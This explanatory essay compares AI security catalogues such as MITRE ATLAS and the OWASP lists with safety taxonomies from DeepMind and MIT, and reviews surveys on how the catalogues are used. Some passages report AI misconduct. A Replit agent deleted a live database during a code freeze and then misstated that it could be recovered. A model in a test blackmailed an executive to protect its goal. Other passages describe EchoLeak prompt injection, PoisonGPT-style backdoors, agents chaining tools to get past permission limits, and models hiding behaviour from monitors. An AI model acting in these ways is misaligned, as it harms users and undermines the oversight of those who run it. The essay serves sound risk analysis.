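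"Knowingly" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Shah and colleagues include a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias, and one that training has taught to believe a harmful action is good. The refund bot might therefore count as misaligned even if it has never deceived anyone. If it doesn't know that the shop objects to the refunds, it might be making a mistake instead. Shah and colleagues chose their risk areas because each needs different remedies, and they don't claim that the areas are exclusive or complete. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary testing to deal with most mistakes, and structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

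At MIT, a group took a different approach and collected other people's lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks by their March 2026 version. They coded most of these by cause, intent and timing:

| Question | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Who causes it? | AI 42%, people 38%, both or unclear 20% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear 30% |
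| When does it happen? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

When the categories are combined, the largest group is harm that people cause deliberately after deployment, at 18%, which includes both attacks on AI products and misuse of them. Harm that AI causes unintentionally after deployment is next, at 14%. Harm that AI causes intentionally after deployment accounts for only 5%, so most of the safety literature is about risks other than AI systems that intend harm.

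These percentages describe what authors write about. If ten frameworks mention leaks of personal data, the repository has ten entries for them. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe any risk is. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

The word "intentional" also has a different meaning here. The repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", so a machine can cause one. For Kumar and colleagues, only an adversary who attacks the system can cause an intentional failure. A model that blackmails an executive to protect its goal is therefore an intentional risk under MIT's definition but an unintentional failure in Microsoft's 2019 list. MIT's definition adds to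 the kind of confusion that partly led Slattery and colleagues to build the repository.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts with the support of many governments, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts loss of control over AI as a malfunction, whereas Shah and colleagues put active loss of control under misalignment, where the AI is the adversary. Safety researchers therefore disagree about whether a dangerous model is more like a faulty machine or an adversary.

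### Where the two kinds of list part

The texts differ most clearly over who causes the harm. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy require an attacker, while OWASP's lists also cover harm caused by careless developers and sometimes by the model. The safety lists include all of these and add cases in which nobody in particular is at fault. Some real cases would be hard to assign to one cause. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own parameters. An analyst using ATLAS would record a theft by that person and might miss that the system initiated it.

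The lists also differ over who is harmed. In the security catalogues, it is usually the organisation that runs the AI system, or its customers. The MIT repository also includes workers who lose good jobs, groups that suffer discrimination, and the environment. Two of its 74 sources consider the welfare of AI systems. Shah and colleagues cover only incidents that could significantly harm humanity, so a bank's loss of $10 million to a hijacked agent would be a major case for OWASP but too small for them to include.

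The security catalogues concentrate on deployed products, although data poisoning happens earlier. The MIT repository has a similar emphasis, with 62% of its risks coming after deployment. Slattery and colleagues worry that this emphasis "may blind us to threats from development itself". A misaligned model could sabotage work inside the company that is training it, before any customer has used it. OWASP would have no product to advise on, and the CVE rules exclude anything that was never publicly available.

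The texts differ most, at least on paper, in the evidence they require. MITRE bases ATLAS on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. Shah and colleagues write that severe harms put researchers in an "evidence dilemma", because they have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would make the harms possible. Waiting for the first case is acceptable with stolen passwords but not with a catastrophe. Even so, they keep to risks whose technical origins they can foresee, and set aside dangers peculiar to superintelligence, for instance. The MIT repository requires the least evidence, since a risk qualifies if it appears in a published framework.

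The blackmail study falls outside ATLAS because it involves no attacker, and further testing would not change that. Misalignment is not missing from ATLAS because of weak evidence, since ATLAS now accepts techniques on academic evidence alone and the study provides more of it than many ATLAS entries do.

Finally, each list is written for readers who can act on it. The catalogues are narrow partly because the security analysts who use them have limited powers. The shop, for example, can cut off its bot's access to reviews, but it can't retrain the model if it rents it. Most of the remedies for misalignment in Shah and colleagues' paper are for the company that trains the model, which would need to find better ways to oversee the model's work and then make better use of that oversight in training. A government could act on some structural risks that neither company could do much about.

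### Four cases classified both ways

The differences are easier to judge in specific cases. The poisoned model here is PoisonGPT, which researchers altered to return false facts and uploaded to a public collection. The classifications under DeepMind and MIT apply their definitions, but neither group published these classifications.

| Case | Security catalogues | DeepMind's areas | MIT's coding |
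|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Prompt injection (LLM01); agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Misuse, on a broad reading | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Replit deletion | Rogue agent (ASI10), among other labels; nothing in ATLAS | Mistake or misalignment | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Blackmail test | Misaligned behaviour (T7) or rogue agent; nothing in ATLAS | Misalignment | AI, intentional, after deployment |
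| Poisoned model | Supply chain (LLM03); data and model poisoning (LLM04) | Misuse, or misalignment from the downloader's point of view | Human, intentional, before deployment |

Everyone agrees that a hostile person caused the harm in EchoLeak, but whether it counts as misuse depends on which of Shah and colleagues' definitions is applied. They first define misuse as harm that the user asks for, which doesn't fit EchoLeak because Copilot's user was an innocent employee and the instructions came from a stranger's email. Later they describe misuse as a human deliberately using the system to cause harm, which would cover the stranger. Some of their remedies for misuse focus on the user. A company could restrict a powerful model to vetted customers and still fall victim to EchoLeak, since the employee would pass any vetting and her question about the budget was harmless. The security catalogues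 are more useful here because they distinguish hidden instructions from typed ones, which helps developers find the fault.

Whether the Replit case was a mistake or misalignment depends on what the agent knew when it deleted the database during a code freeze. If it had lost track of the freeze, or didn't realise that the command would destroy live data, it made a mistake in DeepMind's sense. If it had registered the instruction and went ahead anyway, it would probably be misaligned under the broad definition of "knowingly". The same question applies to its false statement about recovery, and the answer could be different. OWASP can avoid the question by treating the incident as excessive agency, because a developer should separate the databases in either case. But OWASP also calls the agent rogue, which brings the question back because the label suggests more about the cause than anyone has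 established.

The blackmail test involved no attacker, and nobody was harmed because the company was fictional. The threat to a real executive is only a prediction. A security analyst could reasonably object that a prediction isn't an incident, but neither are many techniques that researchers have only demonstrated. The timing is also ambiguous, because the test took place in a laboratory but concerns what an agent might do in a company's mail system. Slattery and colleagues code timing by the stage at which an author presents a risk as occurring, so "after deployment" seems right.

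The poisoned model is the strangest of the four cases, because whether it is misaligned depends on who counts as its developer. It acts against the intentions of the people who originally trained it but does what the person who altered it wanted. If altering a model makes someone its developer, PoisonGPT is aligned with a malicious developer. This distinction matters little to the person who downloads it. Kumar and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may perform well on most inputs, including those its new owner has set aside for testing, and then fail when the attacker's trigger appears. A model that behaved well only when it detected signs of a test would look much the same from outside. The two fields therefore share a technical problem, and a method for finding hidden triggers might also help to find hidden aims.

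### Attempts to join the lists

Some authors continued to treat attacks and accidents together after 2020. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which grew out of a US national security commission, cites Microsoft's 2019 list and NIST's early draft on attacks. It also discusses unintentional failures, including reward hacking and side effects, and notes that these can enter at several points in development and deployment. Security officials therefore had access to this wider view while MITRE was turning the matrix into ATLAS.

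In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team returned to a joint scheme in a white paper on the failures of agents. It divides them into security failures and safety failures, and separately into those new to agents and those already known from other AI systems. A poisoned memory is a security failure. An agent that misinterprets its instructions, or puts its task ahead of people's safety, is a safety failure. Microsoft defines a security failure by its effect, as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the Replit deletion would arguably be one, since the data became unavailable, although nobody attacked anything. The agent's false statements would fit better under safety. The scheme helps a product team that has to deal with both kinds of failure, but it would classify parts of the same incident separately.

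The MIT repository comes closest to a published map between the two kinds of list. Its second classification sorts risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains. One covers attacks on AI systems, and another covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. A company could file its ATLAS entries under the first and see which other risks the repository covers. But the repository's 74 sources include no OWASP or MITRE list. This may be because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that cover a single category of risk, and a security catalogue would count as such a document.

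OWASP's guide to agent threats has limited links in the other direction. It connects several of its threats to entries in the LLM Top 10, relating the manipulation of an agent's goals to prompt injection, for example, and false information that spreads between agents to misinformation. But its detailed description of T7 (misaligned and deceptive behaviour) names no corresponding entry. Instead, OWASP refers readers outside the security lists, to a United Nations University article on machines that learn to lie. It also notes that the threat is at an early stage and that Anthropic and OpenAI have published work on it.

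### Do limits on permissions work whatever the cause?

These cases had different causes, but simple restrictions would have prevented much of the damage. Replit could have kept the agent away from live data, the blackmailing model's emails could have required a person's approval, and Copilot's answers could have been displayed without images from outside addresses. This suggests that a company can limit what an AI system can do and leave researchers to work out why it misbehaves. The idea is older than today's agents. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute advised companies that use machine learning to make sure their "broader system is fault tolerant", even if they hadn't developed the model themselves.

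Safety researchers accept much of this. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers should first try to train a model with the right aims. They should also assume that the training may have failed and treat the model as an "untrusted insider", limiting its access and monitoring its work. Developers don't need to know why a model might misbehave to use these controls, just as a bank can require a second signature on large transfers without knowing why an employee might steal.

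Changing a model's aims can also arguably backfire in a way that limiting its permissions doesn't, because a model that reliably does what people want may also do what criminals want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although other approaches could in principle avoid this. They don't suggest that developers give up on alignment, since they consider misaligned AI catastrophically dangerous too. They recommend adding methods of control, among other things, and particularly emphasise good governance. They are writing about future systems far more capable than a refund bot, but the shop could face a small version of the problem. If it retrained its bot to obey the manager without question, anyone who could pass for the manager would find the shop easier to rob.

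One weakness of permissions is that much harm happens without anyone exceeding them. Kumar and colleagues judged that seven of the 11 attacks in Microsoft's 2019 list don't violate the traditional idea of access, because the attacker only sends the kind of input that any user may send. The refund bot never exceeded its $50 limit, and PoisonGPT could spread its false facts with only permission to answer questions.

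A deeper objection is that relying on permission limits assumes the model isn't trying very hard to get around them. OWASP warns of the "confused deputy", an agent that has more authority than the person it serves and that someone tricks into using it. The standard remedy is to give the agent only the authority that the task needs, which works well against confusion. But OWASP also admits that agents can get past the intended controls by combining several tools in unexpected ways, even when each tool enforces its own restrictions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to write answers to customers, and nobody may have considered that it could copy the file into an answer. An agent trying to leak the file would have good reason to look for such combinations.

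Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 10,000 actions open to an agent would get past a certain limit. If the agent makes one random error a day, it will take 27 years on average to hit one of them. If it deliberately tries 10,000 random actions in an afternoon, it has a 63% chance of success, and if it can read the code that enforces the limit, it may succeed at the first attempt. The limit therefore works very well against accidents but poorly against a capable adversary. A defence can be designed without regard to what causes a breach, but the cause still determines how strong the defence has to be. Security specialists are familiar with human attackers who search for gaps, but they may not be used to an adversary that already works inside the system all day with valid credentials.

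Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the model's abilities and its supervisors' widens. They propose using AI for some of the oversight, which then depends partly on whether the supervising AI has the right aims. They plan for the next several steps in capability and don't promise that their approach would hold against an arbitrarily capable system. They rely on progress being gradual enough for developers to notice when a safeguard starts to fail.

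Limits also don't change a model's aims. If the shop caps its bot's refunds and later connects the bot to a loyalty scheme, the bot will probably start handing out points as well. A company could try to use the limits to correct the aims, for example by punishing the model in training each time a monitor catches it misbehaving. Shah and colleagues caution against this, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour and carry on, and the monitor would then no longer alert the company to it.

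None of this is a good reason to put off limiting permissions. Developers can't yet verify that a model has the right aims, partly because models sometimes recognise tests, so relying on training alone would be worse than relying on limits alone. Limits are also most of what a company that rents its model can control, and it would be foolish to let an agent keep the power to delete live data until experts agree on whether an earlier deletion was a mistake. The objections matter more for the company that trains the model, because it supplies the same model to thousands of customers with different limits, some with hardly any, and only it can change what the model is trying to do. That company can learn very little about what to fix from a report that an agent "exceeded its permissions".

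## Surveys and membership: who makes and uses the catalogues

Microsoft had turned from failures in general to attacks some months before it released the matrix with MITRE. In February 2020, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues published *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews with 28 organisations about securing machine learning. Kumar was also first author of the 2019 list of attacks and accidents. The interviews covered only failures caused by a malicious attacker. The paper excluded "broader safety failures", giving as examples four of the six accidents on the 2019 list, including reward hacking. The interviews therefore can't show whether companies worried more about attackers than about accidents.

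### The 2020 interviews

The team chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning, most of them based in the United States or Europe. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Ten were cybersecurity organisations, and none were startups. At each organisation, the team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though sometimes one person held both roles.

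The usual summary, taken from the paper's introduction, is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. The detailed findings give 22 of 25, because three government bodies didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The difference hardly matters, since the shares are 89% and 88%. A bigger problem is that SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of a news article, turns the result into "nearly 90 percent of organizations". The interviews don't support a claim about organisations in general, although the real share could well have been higher, since a typical food company probably knew less about attacks on models than a cybersecurity firm did.

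The team also read out a list of 11 attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most:

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five others, including attacks on the supply chain | 0 |

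Each organisation could choose only one attack, yet the answers add up to 29. The paper's breakdown by industry also adds up to 29, so perhaps the team counted one organisation twice.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because everyone remembered the Tay chatbot, which one financial company named. Supply-chain attacks had no comparable well-known case and got no votes, but OWASP's voters ranked them third for 2025. Respondents could give only one answer, so the lack of votes doesn't show that nobody worried about supply-chain attacks. Still, the results suggest that practitioners' fears depend on which cases they have heard of.

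Few of the organisations were close to acting on these fears. Five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, whose main concerns were phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow were already hardened against such attacks. The team proposed a searchable collection of attacks, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, and MITRE and Microsoft released one that October. The interviews gave good reason to build it, because they showed that defenders lacked a reference, but they did not show that attacks were common.

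### Surveys since 2025

Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports different concerns in a survey of 300 IT and security professionals. Data exposure was the top concern for 52%, and data poisoning for only 10%. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The two results don't establish that the fear of poisoning fell from about a third of organisations to a tenth, because the 2020 list contained only attacks on machine learning and respondents couldn't choose an ordinary leak of customer data. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues also wrote that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, so practitioners may have worried about data all along.

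*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on 536 responses to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. A security vendor sponsored the survey. Asked which AI-enabled attack techniques they had observed or experienced, 42% of respondents selected adversarial attacks on AI models. This gives some support to the idea that public databases miss many attacks, but respondents decided for themselves what counted, and some may have included minor incidents such as a colleague trying to jailbreak the office chatbot.

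In a survey of over 300 security professionals, Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, found that companies most often protect their AI with existing general-purpose security tools and processes, and least often with products made specifically for AI. Dedicated controls were rarest for the parts that make an agent work: the layer that connects the model to its tools, the agent's credentials, and the prompts, documents and memory that it reads. Respondents worried most about the credentials and the material the agent reads. Zeltser and his co-author have an interest in reporting this gap, since they promote their own matrix for planning AI defences, which covers these parts. The gap is still plausible, because an existing tool may protect a database well and yet let an agent read hostile instructions in a product review.

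Testing is even rarer. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of the security chiefs in its 2026 benchmark had a dedicated AI policy, while 71% hadn't tested their AI systems at all and so could make little use of ATLAS for rehearsing attacks.

One survey concerns behaviour that may not involve an attacker. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that figure from the research firm EMA. An agent could act out of scope because of a hidden instruction, a carelessly granted permission, a misunderstanding or a goal it learned in training, and the figure doesn't show which of these causes is common. It does suggest that many organisations could now answer the question Microsoft left out in 2020.

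There is very little data on how many organisations use the catalogues. In an online Gartner poll, 50% chose NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risk that is separate from NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and 10% chose ATLAS. The poll's question and number of voters are not given, so it is close to worthless as evidence. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM Top 10 in the first 48 hours, which is evidence of interest, but people download many documents they never apply.

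### Who takes part

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense launched its Secure AI project in June 2024 to expand ATLAS. Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, invited further companies to contribute expertise and funding, and asked separately for data on incidents. By May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter could thank 16 participants:

| Type of organisation | Participants |
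|---|---|
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Standard Chartered |
| Security companies | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
| Technology and consulting | Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Sopra Steria |
| Other industries | HCA Healthcare, Siemens, Verizon Business |

No organisation on the list works mainly on AI safety, and the list doesn't include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Most participants defend products and networks, so they are likely to supply cases about attackers. A bank that rents its model has little opportunity to study what the model learned in training. However, the membership doesn't explain why ATLAS excludes accidents, because MITRE made that decision four years before the project began.

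OWASP's project is open to anyone and looks much larger. It announced in September 2026 that it had passed 30,000 members, but these are members of its LinkedIn group, which takes little effort to join. OWASP says hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 list. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who lead the list, write in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that about 29 people scored the candidate risks in the vote that determined three quarters of the ranking.

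Twenty-nine experts is a small group for a ranking that companies treat as the consensus of a profession. A well-chosen group of that size could still produce a good list, and probably a better one than a vote of 30,000 LinkedIn members would. But to judge the list, readers would need to know who the 29 were and how OWASP found them.

Safety organisations do appear in a few places. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a co-author for NIST's 2025 taxonomy, and some scenarios in OWASP's guide to agent threats resemble experiments by the Alignment Research Center and Apollo Research. Safety research has thus reached the security catalogues mostly through its published results, though individual safety researchers may also have contributed to OWASP's work because its membership is open.

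### Laws, assessments and insurance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, though prompt injection could count as an input designed to make a model err. Under the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security, from January 2025, developers writing threat models should consider data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, all of which were on the list that Microsoft's team read out five years earlier.

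These terms were common in academic papers before any of the catalogues existed, so their presence in a law is weak evidence that its drafters relied on ATLAS or NIST. Article 15 is also broader than the catalogues in one respect, because a separate paragraph requires systems to be resilient to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people, whether or not an attacker causes them. If the shop's refund bot were a high-risk system, its overpayments might fall under that paragraph.

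An explicit citation is better evidence of influence, but less so when an organization cites its own work. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* describes a method for assessing AI systems that builds on NIST standards and ATLAS. An official who followed it before buying a product would have to consider ATLAS's threats. But MITRE wrote both documents, so the report could bring ATLAS into procurement but does not show that buyers have adopted it. NIST similarly cited its own taxonomy in its January request for information on securing agents.

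Insurers could eventually give companies a financial reason to use the catalogues. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes the security literature as having converged on a small set of catalogues, chiefly the OWASP lists and ATLAS, and compares the threats in them with what named insurance products cover. If an insurer excluded losses from prompt injection, for instance, its customers would have to take that threat seriously even if they had never read the catalogue entry. The paper shows that authors agree on which catalogues to cite, but it does not show that anyone has changed a policy or a product as a result.

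If the catalogues changed practice, a company might remove an agent's permission after reading an entry, or a type of flaw might become less common after a list publicised it. The SANS surveys offer a rough check. The share of practitioners whose organisation had a formal AI risk programme was 35% in 2025 and 36% in 2026, and the share who said there were no established frameworks for AI audits was 52% and then 54%. Between the two surveys, OWASP published its Agentic Top 10 and ATLAS grew considerably, with no visible effect on these answers. The check is rough because a company can fix a particular flaw without having a formal programme, and because ATLAS and the OWASP lists catalogue attacks and don't set a standard that an auditor could pass or fail a company against.

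### Vendors as authors

Security companies help to write the catalogues and then sell products that address the entries. In OWASP's September announcement, a vice-president responsible for Palo Alto Networks' AI security product says that the company is proud to contribute to the Top Ten. Wilson, who founded the list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. OWASP named four new sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, which all sell security products. It also maintains a directory of AI security products. Companies can benefit without contributing. Akamai presents its AI firewall alongside the 2026 list and writes that the firewall stops threats "all over the kill chain" (at every stage of an attack).

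The worry is that vendors will favour risks they can sell a defence against, but they have some good answers. Security companies see attacks on many customers, so a list written without them would lose much of the available knowledge. OWASP publishes its lists for free, and much of its advice requires no new product. Misinformation has stayed on the list although security vendors have had little to sell against it. The lists also haven't been very effective at promoting sales, since Zeltser found AI-specific products in last place.

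The voting method also gives some protection against a few biased voters. OWASP combined the scores into a median rank for each risk, and the median of 29 votes is the 15th in order. If three voters moved a favourite risk from the bottom of their lists to the top, its median could move no further than the vote three places away in that order. The method doesn't protect against a shared bias, however. If most of the 29 worked for security companies, the median voter probably would too. OWASP could largely settle the matter by publishing the votes with each voter's type of employer, so that anyone could check whether vendors ranked the risks differently from buyers.

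Vendors also criticise the catalogues to present alternatives. In its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), Cisco objects that ATLAS covers content safety and multi-agent systems poorly, relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, and doesn't prescribe controls. The first objection is partly out of date after the 2026 releases. On the second, MITRE deliberately chose to rely on documented attacks, but has relaxed this by accepting academic results. The third is fair if it means that nothing in ATLAS is mandatory, but ATLAS does list mitigations.

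*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), an independent study, describes a search of the AI Incident Database, the research literature and machine-learning code repositories for threats missing from ATLAS. It lists cases from the database and the literature and arranges them by ATLAS's stages of attack. That arrangement can include attacks ATLAS lacks, but would not work for a missing kind of cause.

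### Checklists and whether they help

A company can tick off a list of ten risks without making its product any safer, and Bromiley suspects that something similar happens when companies assess suppliers. In the SANS survey, 69% of organisations ran AI-specific assessments of third parties, while 47% trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit. He concludes that the assessments must be form-filling, which goes a little beyond the figures. If both percentages refer to all respondents, as few as 16% of organisations may do both, and a company could reasonably examine one supplier closely and trust another.

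The best evidence on checklists comes from ordinary software. *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed code containing vulnerabilities. Some were asked only to look for security problems, others also had a security checklist, and a third group had a checklist tailored to the code. Asking reviewers to look for security problems made them far more likely to find the vulnerabilities, but neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone. If this carries over to AI, a catalogue may help mainly by getting people to look for security problems. It may not carry over, because experienced developers already know about SQL injection, while a developer who has never heard of indirect prompt injection is unlikely to look for it.

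No published study appears to compare how many real flaws a team finds using ATLAS or an OWASP list with how many a similar team finds without them. The closest is *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), in which Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods to one company's system. The system uses language models to read customers' emails and produce market reports. One method, ThreatFinderAI, is a tool that draws on ATLAS and on OWASP's AI Exchange, which is separate from the Top 10.

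The researchers then checked which risks in the 2025 LLM Top 10 each method had identified. Nine of the ten were relevant to the system. ThreatFinderAI covered four: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, poisoning and unbounded consumption. A second method covered the same four but linked disclosure to fewer parts of the system, and the third missed prompt injection. None covered excessive agency, misinformation, supply-chain risks, improper output handling or system prompt leakage.

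This test measures whether the methods agree with OWASP's list, since nobody attacked the system to find out which threats were real. The result is still informative because a tool built partly on ATLAS missed the two risks that depend least on an attacker. A team that relied on it could prepare carefully for a hostile email and never check whether the model had more authority than it needed.

Seven of the company's developers rated the methods after reading a report on the results. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Some asked for templates and checklists to fit into their normal work. This request is a serious point against critics of checklists, because a small team without a security specialist may otherwise do nothing. In the IANS benchmark, 71% of security chiefs reported no tests at all, so a superficial test would often be an improvement,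 provided nobody mistakes it for a thorough one.

### Do people classify the same flaw the same way?

If two analysts put the same incident under different entries, counts and comparisons based on the catalogue become unreliable. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

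In a hypothetical example, two people agree on 80 of 100 cases and would agree on 17 by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) report that two of them sorted 100 GitHub security advisories by the 2025 LLM Top 10 with a good agreement score of 0.76. However, both worked from detailed written instructions, which an ordinary analyst wouldn't have. They also gave 37% of the advisories more than one label. With several labels allowed, prompt injection was among the three most common risks, at 18%. This fits the suspicion that counts with one label per incident miss many prompt injections because they record the consequence instead.

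Machine classification went less well. For the 2026 list, Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort incidents into 20 categories, and people checked a sample. The labels were right 93% of the time for prompt injection and supply chain, 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. The models often confused hidden context exposure with prompt injection, which is understandable because attackers may expose a system's instructions to write a better injection. When Lambros and Wilson applied the same scheme to 46 agent incidents that another OWASP team had collected, it reproduced only 26% of the labels.

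Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts for such errors, but the correction is shaky for harm without an attacker. Only 342 of the 6,639 classified incidents came from a database of AI harms; the rest came from vulnerability databases. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had no measurement of how many harm cases the models missed, so they assumed that the models found roughly 1%. Taken literally, ten correct labels would stand for about 1,000 cases, more than the whole collection of harm records. They give the results wide uncertainty ranges, which seems wise. Kappa between the expert ranking and the incident ranking was about 0.20, with a range that includes zero.

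### Security professionals in AI risk work

Security staff have taken on much of the responsibility for AI inside companies. In the SANS surveys, the share of security teams with a role in governing their organisation's AI rose from 68% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance found that security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations. These surveys mostly reached security and IT people, who may overestimate their own role. Zeltser's respondents said the security chief or central security leadership was in charge at fewer than half of organisations.

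It is less clear that a security background changes which risks people notice. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that people with security education or experience were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning showed no significant link. But they had only 12 respondents, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference. The result for work experience in machine learning narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so the study can't establish that the two professions differ. They also didn't ask about misalignment.

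The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change is good evidence that the government had come to find "security" a more attractive word than "safety". The institute had apparently not given up on misalignment, because in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.
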